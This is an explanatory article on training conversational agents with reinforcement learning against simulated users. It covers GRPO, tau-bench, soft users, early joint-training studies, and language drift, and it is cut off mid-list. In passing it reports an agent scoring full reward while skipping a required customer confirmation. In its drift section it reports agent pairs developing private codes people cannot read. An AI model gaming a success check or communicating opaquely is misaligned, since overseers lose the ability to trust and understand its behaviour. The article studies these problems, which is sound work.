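# Adversarial and co-evolving user simulators for agent reinforcement learning

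## What is a simulated user, and why change it while the agent trains?

A simulated user is a program, today usually a language model, that plays the person's side of a conversation with an AI agent. The agent is the language model being trained to help, serve or persuade people over several turns, often with tools such as a shop's order database. Developers run thousands of conversations between the two, score each outcome, and adjust the agent towards behaviour that scored well. The simulated user usually stays the same throughout training. In co-evolution, it changes in response to the agent's progress, so that it becomes harder to deal with, more varied or more like a real person.

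For example, a customer wants a refund for an 80-dollar jacket that arrived twelve days ago and is too tight. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, refunds only the card used to pay, and requires the agent to get a clear yes from the customer before filing a return. The agent knows these rules but must ask the customer, who has never read them, for the order number, 4127. A good conversation adds one new entry to the shop's database, recording the jacket's return and the 80-dollar refund to the original card.

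### How an agent learns from conversations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt a task and scoring the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next move, and in a language model that rule is the network itself. (The shop's policy is its written rules about returns.) *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the interaction history and returns a probability for each possible action, here a message or a tool call. A rollout is one complete conversation, from greeting to outcome. The reward is a number for how well it went, such as 1 if the database ends up right and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the probabilities to increase the expected reward.

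How far to shift them depends on the algorithm. A common choice for conversational agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size just to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It runs the same task several times and compares each rollout with the average of its group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

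$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the agent has the jacket conversation four times and only the first ends in the right refund. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the first rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5 and the other three have −0.5 each. The update makes everything the agent wrote in the first conversation more likely, and everything it wrote in the others somewhat less likely. In this simple form, every word in a rollout has the same advantage, so a polite greeting gets as much credit as the question that brought out the order number. Training can distinguish the two only over many groups of rollouts. The training objective also contains a KL penalty, which discourages the policy's output probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, usually the agent as it was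 before reinforcement learning.

If all four conversations succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and training on them doesn't change the agent. Four failures waste the computation in the same way. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the probability that every rollout in a group gets the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of success and $G$ is the number of rollouts. For groups of eight, this is under 1% when the agent succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 92% when it succeeds 99% of the time. In practice, Koyluoglu found that a small untrained model got 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 maths problems either all right or all wrong in eight attempts.

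### Why a program plays the customer

Training an agent takes too many conversations to hold them all with real people. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 128 tasks at every training step and ran eight conversations on each, for a total of 1,024 conversations of up to 16 turns per step. GRPO also needs the eight conversations on each task to start from an identical point. People cannot provide this, because a customer who has explained the tight jacket once remembers doing so the next time. Li and colleagues also cite cost, safety and privacy, and an agent early in training will refund the wrong orders. Recordings of old conversations cannot replace a simulator, because they contain no answers to questions the original agent never asked.

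The most common substitute is a language model with a prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each task, the language model receives an instruction, hidden from the agent, that gives the customer's name, goal and temperament. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". For the jacket, the instruction might read, "Your order is 4127. The jacket is too tight. You want the money on your card, not a voucher. You are in a hurry." The simulated customer receives the agent's messages but not its database calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

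When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's replies contained every fact the customer needed. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if both are true. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction after trial runs until it allowed only one correct outcome. The check is fast and needs no human judge, but they point out that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the shop's rules by filing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation.

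A shop cares about the hundredth refund as much as the first, so the benchmark also has a measure of consistency. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that handles the jacket correctly in six attempts out of eight has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of 15/70, about 0.21. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try and had a pass^8 below 25%. Those scores are out of date, but the measure is still useful. A successor benchmark, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes them as tasks in which both the user and the agent can call tools, much as a caller to technical support changes settings on their own phone.

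Qian and colleagues used this kind of test to train agents. They built eight sets of tasks (one adapted from τ-bench, others about travel booking, persuasion or guessing games), trained agents on five of them with GRPO, and kept three for testing only. In the main training runs the simulated user was always Qwen3-32B, because stronger models cost too much to use throughout. At the 2024 price of 23 US cents per simulated τ-bench customer, a single training step of 1,024 conversations would cost about 235 dollars, not counting the agent. With this fixed simulated user, a 4-billion-parameter agent's average score rose from 0.29 to 0.53, above GPT-4o's 0.44, although part of the gain came from a first phase in which the agent imitated GPT-4o's conversations. When real people replaced the simulated user in one of the unseen guessing games, the agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78. The people treated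 the game as a joint effort and gave hints, whereas the simulated user had mostly answered yes, no or maybe.

### Soft users, and the end of the lesson

In customer service, unlike in that guessing game, simulated users tend to be easier for the agent than real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews research that found prompted language models to be predictable, cooperative and well-structured as customers. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared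 with 15% for people, and wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, compared with 29% for people.

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a partner a soft user, meaning one that is more compliant than real people. A soft user playing the jacket customer gives a name, order number, delivery date and reason in the first message, while a real person types only that the jacket doesn't fit and waits for a reply.

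The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The participants were crowd workers playing a part, and someone with a real 80 dollars at stake may well be harder to deal with. The score is also rough, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to have succeeded. A lower success rate also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four models built specifically to imitate users brought the agent's success rate below its rate with human users, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

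Softness matters more because an agent trained with GRPO eventually learns little from soft customers. By the time it satisfies a given customer 99 times in a hundred, nine groups of attempts in ten teach it nothing, because every attempt in the group gets the same reward. Careful task selection delays this. Koyluoglu's method predicts, before any text is generated, which maths problems will produce both successes and failures within a group, and it increased the accuracy gain from training by about 32%. But selection can only move effort to tasks where the agent's results still vary, and a fixed pool of customers runs out of such tasks.

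Well before that point, the agent may have learned the wrong thing. If the simulated customer always produces the order number on the second request, an agent that just asks twice will look competent until it meets a customer who can't find the number. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call this the static-counterpart mismatch and measure it as the agent's average reward with its training partner minus its average reward with partners it has not met. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to divide up books, hats and balls by bargaining with a frozen 4-billion-parameter model. It reached a deal 86.5% of the time with that partner, but 52.3% and 43.1% of the time with two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 respectively.

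### Four objectives for a simulated user

A simulated user that can change needs something to change towards. Write $R_A$ for the agent's reward and $R_U$ for the simulated user's.

The simulated customer and the agent can share a reward, $R_U = R_A$, so that the customer scores 1 whenever the refund goes through. Wang and colleagues note that most research on training several agents together assumes a common reward. A shared reward suits the jacket example reasonably well, since customer and shop both want a valid refund processed. But training then makes an already cooperative customer even more cooperative, because it improves by making the agent's work easy, for example by giving the order number in the first line, in exactly the format the database accepts.

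Reversing the sign of the customer's reward gives an adversarial user, with $R_U = -R_A$, which is rewarded when the agent fails. This user may find real weaknesses in the agent, for instance by being vague about the delivery date. It may also learn never to give the order number, which makes every agent fail but is not how a customer who wants an 80-dollar refund would behave. MASP, the method of Liu and colleagues, therefore rewards the user for hindering the agent's progress and adds a second reward term for behaving rationally.

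A third objective rewards the simulator for sounding like a real user and does not include the agent's success. A discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones, estimates the probability $D(u)$ that the simulated messages $u$ are real. The simulator's reward is then $R_U = D(u)$. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this type as one ingredient in training its simulator, UserLM-2.0. A simulated customer built this way is only as difficult as the people in the data were.

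The last objective is meant to avoid the empty lessons. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate with a particular customer and set $R_U = p(1-p)$. This is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at $p = 1/2$. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO's update is also largest at $p = 1/2$. In the group of four, the advantages, ignoring their signs, add up to 3.0 with one success and about 3.46 with two. *SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore favours customers with whom the agent succeeds about half the time. Unlike the other three formulas, this one depends on a success rate, so the trainer has to run several conversations with the same customer to compute one score.

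These aims conflict. Suppose a simulated customer states the order number at once and thanks the agent, and the agent has already learned to handle such customers. This customer gets the highest possible score under a shared reward. It may also score well with the discriminator, because some real customers behave this way. But it gets the lowest score under the adversarial reward, and close to zero under the reward for intermediate difficulty.

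### Weights, profile or program

Whichever objective the designers choose, they also have to decide which part of the simulated user to change. They can train the weights of the language model that plays the customer. Training both the agent and the customer this way, in turn or together, is called joint training. It takes more memory and compute because there is a second model to train.

Researchers can also change a simulated user without training its model, by choosing a different profile for the model to act out. The new profile might describe a customer whose jacket was delivered 29 days ago instead of 12, or one with less patience or less trust in chatbots. SEAD does this and keeps the weights of its role-playing model fixed. The model's acting ability limits this approach, because a model that cannot stay irritable for ten turns still won't be able to when given an irritable profile.

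Developers can instead edit the instructions and code around the model. In *EAU* (2026), a "meta-agent" does this, using the training conversations and statistics to revise the simulated user and parts of the environment while the agent trains. If the jacket customer kept blurting out details that the agent was supposed to look up, an edit could forbid this from the next round on. A developer can read such an edit, or a new profile, before it takes effect, whereas a change in the model's weights shows only in the conversations that follow.

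## What did joint training achieve before large language models?

Before a language model could play a customer from a prompt, programmers wrote the customer by hand. The usual design was the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann and colleagues presented in 2007. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a program that draws a random goal the agent cannot see and keeps a stack of everything it still has to state or ask. At each turn, the program follows fixed rules to act on the top of the stack. In the jacket example, the stack might hold "the jacket is too tight" and, underneath, "refund to my card". If the agent asks for the order number, a rule puts "order 4127" on top, and the simulated customer gives it next. These programs work with labels called dialogue acts, such as *inform(order = 4127)*,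 and use a sentence template to turn each label into words.

A simulator's hand-written rules fit only one kind of task. Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* that a programmer who moves from restaurants to refunds has to design the simulator again. In *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, Liu and Lane (2017) thought that building a reliable simulator was often as difficult as building a good agent. Much of the early work on training both sides therefore had a more modest aim than today's. Researchers wanted a usable simulated user without having to write one, and few were trying to make the user harder for the agent to handle.

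### Two learners in small games

Papangelis, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning*, credit English and Heeman (2005) with the first attempt to train policies for two conversational agents. The agents had to agree on a furniture layout. Each had only 32 possible states and five possible actions, but English and Heeman still reported trouble getting the policies to converge. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014) explain why in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies*. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the environment stays the same. When two policies learn from each other, each is the other's environment, so a move that earned a reward early in training may earn nothing later.

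In *Co-adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Chandramohan and colleagues (2012) proposed that a dialogue system and its simulated user should adapt to each other, as people do when they talk. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer from recorded conversations the rewards that each side seemed to pursue. They still trained each side with an algorithm designed for a single learner.

Georgila and colleagues tested whether algorithms designed for several learners would do better than Q-learning, a standard single-learner method. Two agents divided apples and oranges by making and accepting offers. One earned 300 points for an apple and 200 for an orange, the other earned the reverse, and each move lost 10 points. With five of each fruit, the best deal gives each agent its five favourites, worth 1,500 points before the deduction for the move, so the smallest possible gap from 1,500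 is 10. After five training phases of 100,000 negotiations each, pairs trained with Q-learning ended an average of 45.4 points away from 1,500. Pairs trained with policy hill-climbing, which changes the probabilities of moves in small steps, ended 22.9 to 29.5 points away. The hill-climbing pairs needed about 225,000 negotiations per phase to converge, even though the game had only two kinds of move. Georgila and colleagues tested the policies only against each other and planned to test them with people next.

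Barlier, Pérolat and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Machine Dialogue as a Stochastic Game*, looked for a stronger guarantee. In their game, each player has a secret number from one to five and tries to guess the other's first, by asking whether it is above or below some value. Players sometimes mishear, and can pay 0.2 points to ask for confirmation. One side's gain is the other's loss, as with the adversarial reward $R_U = -R_A$. If $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_U$ are the strategies of the agent and the user, such a game has a single value:

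$$V^* = \max_{\sigma_A} \min_{\sigma_U} V(\sigma_A, \sigma_U) = \min_{\sigma_U} \max_{\sigma_A} V(\sigma_A, \sigma_U)$$

An agent that plays the maximising strategy can expect at least $V^*$ against any opponent, because $V^*$ is calculated against the worst-case opponent. An algorithm that solves for $V^*$ produced players that asked for confirmation more often as the rate of mishearing rose from 0 to 40%. Players trained with Q-learning did not learn to ask for confirmation.

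Cooperative tasks have no such guarantee. Games that are not purely competitive can have many equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither side can improve by changing alone. Two agent-user pairs can therefore both succeed while following different conventions, and an agent from one pair may fail with the user from the other. Barlier and colleagues warn that if two agents have each learned an optimal strategy separately and then meet, "nothing can be said about the learnt policy". Laroche and Genevay (2017) found a version of this problem in *The Negotiation Dialogue Game*. They optimised a negotiation policy separately for each of several simulated users, and performance varied strongly when they tried the policies on the other users.

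### Liu and Lane train both sides in turn

Liu and Lane applied joint training to a service task, finding a restaurant. They trained on 1,612 recorded conversations from a public research challenge. The agent and the simulated user were small neural networks that chose from 52 and 100 dialogue acts, respectively, and templates supplied the wording.

Each network first learned by imitation, training separately on the recordings to predict what its side would do next. After this supervised stage, the two networks could converse with each other, but not very successfully.

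The two networks then talked to each other. The simulated user received a random goal, such as a cheap Italian restaurant in the north of the city, and the agent kept a running estimate of that goal. After turn $k$, both sides got the same reward:

$$r_k = D(g^U, g^A_k) - D(g^U, g^A_{k-1})$$

Here $g^U$ is the user's true goal, $g^A_k$ is the agent's estimate of it, and $D$ scores how well the two match. The user and the agent receive the same reward, $R_U = R_A$. If $D$ simply counted correct details, each would earn one point for a turn in which the agent learned the detail "Italian", and nothing if the user repeated it in a later turn.

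Liu and Lane froze one network and updated the other for 100 conversations, then swapped the roles for the next 100, and continued until training converged. Freezing kept each learner's partner fixed for a while, as ordinary reinforcement learning assumes. They tried two update rules. REINFORCE makes each act more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) also trains a second network to predict the reward, which makes the updates less noisy.

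The supervised agent and user simulator completed 35.3% of their tasks. Training only the agent with reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 50.2% with REINFORCE and 50.6% with A2C. Training both raised it to 61.1% and 64.7%, respectively.

The improvement from 35.3% to about 50% came from the agent, since its user had not changed. The further 11 to 14 points could have come from either the agent or the user, because by then the user had spent half the training learning to help the agent succeed. During evaluation, Liu and Lane made the simulated user sample its acts at random from its learned probabilities, partly to stop the pair from "exploiting the game". This adds variety, but the agent is still talking to the user it trained with. They report no test with another simulator or with people.

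### A better agent or an easier user

A little notation shows what is missing. Let $S(a, u)$ be the success rate of agent $a$ with user $u$, where $a_0$ and $u_0$ are the supervised versions and $a_1$ and $u_1$ the jointly trained ones. Then

$$S(a_1,u_1) - S(a_0,u_0) = [S(a_1,u_0) - S(a_0,u_0)] + [S(a_1,u_1) - S(a_1,u_0)]$$

The first bracket is the agent's improvement with its original user. The second is what the trained agent gains when the trained user replaces the original one. Liu and Lane measured only the left-hand side, which is the sum of the two. Separating them requires a conversation between the trained agent and the original user. Testing the agent with a third user that took no part in the training would be fairer still.

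Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020), in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*, ran that second kind of test using MultiWOZ, a collection of over 10,000 conversations in which one person helps another with hotels, trains, restaurants and other services. They gave each side its own reward as well as a common one, because only the user knows the goal and only the agent can see the database. The user lost a point for requesting information before stating all its requirements, and the agent lost a point for answering a request late. Both gained five points for each part of the task they finished and 20 for complete success. Separate networks predicted the three rewards, and each side learned from its own reward and the common one.

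Takanobu and colleagues then tried every agent with a hand-written user from a standard testing platform. The table gives success rates over 1,000 goals.

| How the agent was trained | With its own simulated user | With the hand-written user |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 49.7% | 84.2% |
| Reinforcement learning for the agent only | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Both sides, by Liu and Lane's alternating method | 64.6% | 82.5% |
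| Both sides, with all rewards pooled | 66.6% | 86.4% |
| Both sides, with separate rewards | 70.1% | 87.7% |

The method with separate rewards gained 20.4 points over supervised learning when tested with its own partner and 3.5 points with the hand-written user. Liu and Lane's alternating method gained 14.9 points with its own partner and lost 1.7 with the hand-written user. With 1,000 goals, a difference of less than about three points could easily be chance, so the alternating method produced no measurable improvement in the agent here. Liu and Lane's own experiment used different data and networks, so this result doesn't settle what happened there, but it makes their last 11 to 14 points hard to attribute to the agent.

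In the opposite test, Takanobu and colleagues paired each trained user with a hand-written agent. Success was 51.7% with the supervised user and 83.7% with the user trained jointly with separate rewards. Joint training therefore improved the user most, largely correcting the weaker half of the supervised pair.

A simulated user that is easier for the agent isn't necessarily less realistic. A simulated customer who never mentions half of what they want, or who ignores questions, makes the agent's task harder in ways that real customers usually don't. Tseng and colleagues counted such faults after adapting their networks to new topics with only 300 conversations each. Before reinforcement learning, the simulated user failed to answer 47.3% of the agent's questions and repeated itself 10.1% of the time. Afterwards, these rates fell to 32.6% and 1.5%.

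Tseng and colleagues also compared joint training with training the agent alone, on the full MultiWOZ data, and found a small difference. Supervised learning gave 58.0% success. With a reward at the end of each conversation, training the agent alone gave 70.7% and training both sides gave 71.6%. With a reward at every turn, the figures were 70.3% and 73.0%. Each agent was again talking to its own user simulator, so even these gains of one to three points may not be due to a better agent.

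### Small language models in both roles

In 2022 two groups replaced these purpose-built networks with pretrained language models that were tiny by today's standards. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) used a compressed version of GPT-2 for both the agent and the user simulator. After supervised training on human conversations, they froze the agent and trained the user simulator for 100 cycles of 128 conversations, then froze the improved simulator and trained the agent for another 100 cycles. The reward was 1 for a successful conversation and 0 otherwise. Between reinforcement updates, they repeated supervised training on the human conversations to keep the wording natural.

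They also mixed the pairs, which makes it possible to fill in both brackets of the formula:

| Agent | Success with the supervised user | Success with the reinforced user |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Reinforced with the supervised user | 86.5% | 90.1% |
| Reinforced with the reinforced user | 84.1% | 92.9% |

(The 86.9% assumes that a label in the published table, which gives an agent's name where a user's should be, is a misprint.)

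Joint training raised success by 9.9 points, from 83.0% to 92.9%. Pairing the jointly trained agent with the supervised user raised success by only 1.1 points, and pairing the supervised agent with the reinforced user raised it by 3.9. The remaining 4.9 points appeared only when the jointly trained agent was paired with the user it trained with.

The agent in the middle row never trained with the reinforced user. Its own improvement of 3.5 points and the user's 3.9 add up to 7.4, close to the 7.1 points that this pair actually gained. Since this pair gained nothing extra from being combined, the 4.9 points seem to come from partners adapting to each other during training. With 1,000 conversations per cell, though, the sampling error on the 4.9 points is about four points either way.

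Liu, Ou and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They compare the 92.9% with the 90.1% and infer that an agent learns better from a better user. But with the supervised user the order is reversed, 84.1% against 86.5%. The agent trained with a given user scores highest with that user, so neither user provides an unbiased comparison of the agents.

On recorded human conversations, a more neutral test, the supervised agent succeeded 71.5% of the time, the agent trained alone 70.7%, and the jointly trained agent 74.0%. The 2.5-point gain over supervised learning was statistically significant ($p = 0.03$) and is probably the best evidence in these experiments that joint training improved the agent itself. However, it is smaller than the 9.9-point gain measured when the jointly trained agent and simulator talked to each other.

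In a recorded conversation, the person's replies can't adapt to what the agent says. In one example from *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022), the agent asks where the taxi should pick the person up, and the recorded person, who was answering a different question, replies with an arrival time. Cheng and colleagues wanted to replace tests on recordings with live conversations between the agent and a simulator built on T5, another early language model. One agent succeeded in 85.4% of the recorded conversations and 91.0% of those with the simulator. Cheng and colleagues then trained both the agent and the simulator with reinforcement learning, in alternating blocks of 200 conversations, and success averaged 97.1% over five runs.

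Cheng and colleagues report no mixed pairings, so it is unclear how much of those last six points came from the agent and how much from the user. By their automatic scores, the responses became less fluent and the conversations less coherent. One reinforced agent gave a restaurant's name and postcode as "Cote is cb21uf". The success check looks for the right values in the reply, which a clipped sentence can supply as well as a polite one. This clipped language is a small step towards the private languages that trained pairs can develop. Adding a fluency score to the reward improved the sentences on average but made training erratic, with success between 79.6% and 96.9% depending on the random seed.

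### What people were asked to judge

Several of these groups had human judges read conversations but not take part in them. Takanobu and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of conversations about the same goal, with 100 pairs for each comparison of two methods. The workers rated the method with separate rewards more successful than the supervised pair in 68 cases and less successful in six. They rated it more successful than the alternating method in 64 cases and less successful in 12. In Tseng and colleagues' study, 14 assessors preferred the reinforced agent's task performance to the supervised agent's in 74% of comparisons, and found the reinforced user more human-like in 70.5%.

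The second of Tseng's figures is good evidence that the simulated user had become more realistic. The judgements of success are weaker evidence about the agent, because it was paired with its own trained user in every conversation. Neither a human reader nor an automatic score can tell whether a task went smoothly because of the agent or the user.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, had already compared simulators with a better design. They trained a system with each simulator, tested each system with all the simulators, and hired people to talk to the systems. Liu and Lane, Takanobu and colleagues, and Tseng and colleagues do not report having people talk to their jointly trained agents.

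### What language-model agents inherited

Researchers continued to use supervised warm starts after large language models arrived. Takanobu and colleagues needed one because their agent could combine any of 172 dialogue acts in a turn, which created far too many possibilities to explore from scratch. A modern language model can already hold a conversation, yet Qian and colleagues trained their agent to imitate GPT-4o's conversations before they applied GRPO.

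Researchers also kept alternating updates when they moved to language models, at least the small ones of 2022, and they trained each side in longer blocks. Liu and Lane switched sides every 100 conversations, while Liu, Ou and colleagues trained the user for 12,800 before updating the agent. Long blocks give each learner a steadier partner but also more time to specialise in that partner. Alternation isn't essential either, since updating both sides at once did slightly better in Takanobu and colleagues' comparison, even with the rewards pooled.

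Testing an agent with users it did not train with is about as old as joint training. *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) traces the practice to Schatzmann and colleagues in 2005 and tests each agent on both a hand-written and a learned simulator. Wang and colleagues make the same comparison for language-model agents and express it as a single number, the static-counterpart mismatch.

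The shared reward suits today's simulators less well. In 2017, simulated users were unrealistic mainly because they were bad at the task, so rewarding them for finishing it made them more realistic. Prompted language models are already too cooperative, and the same reward would make them more so.

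## Can an agent and its simulated user drift into a private language?

When an agent and its simulated user share a reward, training can change what their words mean. If the reward depends only on whether the agent files the right refund, for example, any message that leads it to do so scores the same, whether or not a person would understand the message.

Suppose the jacket customer wants either a refund or an exchange and can send only one word, "refund" or "blue". The agent reads the word and files one or the other, and both sides get 1 if the filing matches the wish. Write $w$ for the wish, $m$ for the message, and $\pi_U$ and $\pi_A$ for the two policies. The expected reward is

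$$R = \sum_w P(w) \sum_m \pi_U(m \mid w)\,\pi_A(w \mid m)$$

Swapping the two words in both policies at once leaves this sum unchanged. An agent and simulator that use "blue" to mean refund and "refund" to mean exchange therefore score as well as a pair that speaks English. With ten wishes and ten words, English is only one of 10!, or about 3.6 million, perfect codes.

An agent and a simulated customer that start out in English can have an incentive to abandon it, because English is ambiguous. Suppose the agent responds to "I want my money back" with a card refund 80% of the time and wrongly issues a voucher the rest of the time. One day the customer happens to write "blue", the agent happens to refund the card, and both get a reward of 1. The update makes the customer more likely to write "blue" when its goal is a refund, and the agent more likely to refund the card when it reads "blue".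 Once the agent responds correctly to "blue" more than 80% of the time, the customer earns more reward on average by writing "blue" than by writing "I want my money back".

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar, as in "jacket jacket refund refund 4127". A language model trained on ordinary text can detect it because it gives such a message a very low probability.

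In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe. An agent might use "blue" to mean a refund, for example, and one of Lazaridou and colleagues' networks used "tree" for the ground. The researchers checked for this drift with a second model that estimates how probable a message is as a description of a given picture.

Pragmatic drift is a gap between what a person would understand by a message and what the trained partner understands. For example, a simulated customer might write "I'd like my money back" when it will accept only a card refund, and "Could I have my money back?" when it would also accept a voucher. Both sentences are fluent and true of a customer who wants money back, so both pass the two automatic checks. But the agent now chooses between card and voucher based on a difference that no person would notice. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate pragmatic drift by subtracting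 an agent's success with people from its success with its training partner, which requires human participants.

### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chose a task that let them compare every message with a correct one. One network translated French photo captions into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair to produce the right German, with no reward for the quality of the English. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

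The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first network wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and kept repeating the last word. The second network still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, but it changed the jacket to a shirt. One trained pair of networks used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

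Most of the improvement was possible without a new language. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network, so that its English could not change, and trained only the second, the German score rose to 22.37, achieving about three quarters of the full gain.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding good English directly, by adding a term for how probable each message was under a separate language model. With a model trained on Wikipedia text, the English score recovered to 21.63. But a fluent message can still have the wrong meaning. Their example is "democracy is a political system", which is good English but doesn't report two elephants and a lion. They therefore added another term for how well the message matched the photograph. With both terms, and a language model trained on captions, English reached 26.24 and German 27.86. The German score was higher than in the unconstrained run, so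 the private language had not been a particularly good solution to the task.

### What happened when people listened

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their trained speakers with people. In their game, a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener tries to pick the scene described. Both get a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Most of the speakers began as a captioning model trained on human descriptions. The table shows success on difficult pairs of scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

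| Speaker | With the listener it trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model trained further on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captioning practice together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model, trained choice of sentence | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that never saw human language did best with its partner but no better than chance with people. Every speaker whose language the reward had altered did better than the unaltered captioning model with its own partner but worse with people, which is more worrying for anyone training a customer-service agent.

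The KL penalty, with the original captioning model as its reference, restored most of the grammar and raised success with people from 62% to 69%. It is weaker against pragmatic drift, because when a customer would be likely to write either of two sentences, choosing between them by a private rule barely increases the penalty.

In the row with captioning practice, the speaker kept learning from human captions while it learned from the reward. Giving that practice ten times the weight did not improve results with people, who succeeded 69% of the time at the higher weight.

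Reranking was the only remedy in the table that did better than the captioning model when paired with people. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model, sampled 20 sentences from it for each scene, and used the reward to train only a small model that picked one of them. The reward could change which sentence the speaker chose but not how it built sentences. The method fails if none of the 20 sentences suits the situation. They expect this to happen often with a general-purpose language model that doesn't know the task.

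A speaker and listener can develop a private code even when the speaker only chooses among good sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues limited the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When only the choosing model learned, the trained listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the image-recognition networks of both speaker and listener learned as well, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people had to guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The two networks had evidently come to associate the sentence with something else, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. The drop among people is small, and with a few hundred judgements it could be partly chance,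 but the gap between the two kinds of listener widened each time another network was allowed to learn.

A frozen partner can't develop a private language with the agent, because it doesn't change during training. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. Success with people rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for one of the two rerankers. It barely changed for the other reranker and fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker with captioning practice. A speaker can still adapt to a frozen listener's quirks. The reranker that reached 86% with people scored 93% with the frozen listener. Wang, Cai and colleagues found a similar gap when they moved their bargaining agent away from its training partner.

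### Going back to human language

Some experimental evidence supports Liu, Ou and colleagues' practice of returning to human conversations between reinforcement updates. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of combining supervised learning from human captions with self-play, in which two networks train on a shared reward. The goal was to train a listener to pick the right picture out of ten from an English caption.

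Supervised learning had to come before self-play. The words the pair already knew then limited what the remaining words could mean, so self-play could fill the gaps in the human data. When self-play came first, the pair invented a complete code of its own. Supervised examples then corrected only a few words, so two words could end up with the same meaning.

However, one round of human data at the start was not enough. In the picture game, alternating between supervised training and self-play did much better. Each block of self-play usually made the listener worse at English, but the next supervised block more than made up for it. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. Training 50 pairs from different random starting points and combining them into one listener helped more, presumably because a quirk of one pair is unlikely to appear in the other 49.

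All of this needs human data that suits the task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, replaced it with periodic relearning:

1. Copy the current network, the "student", to make a "teacher".
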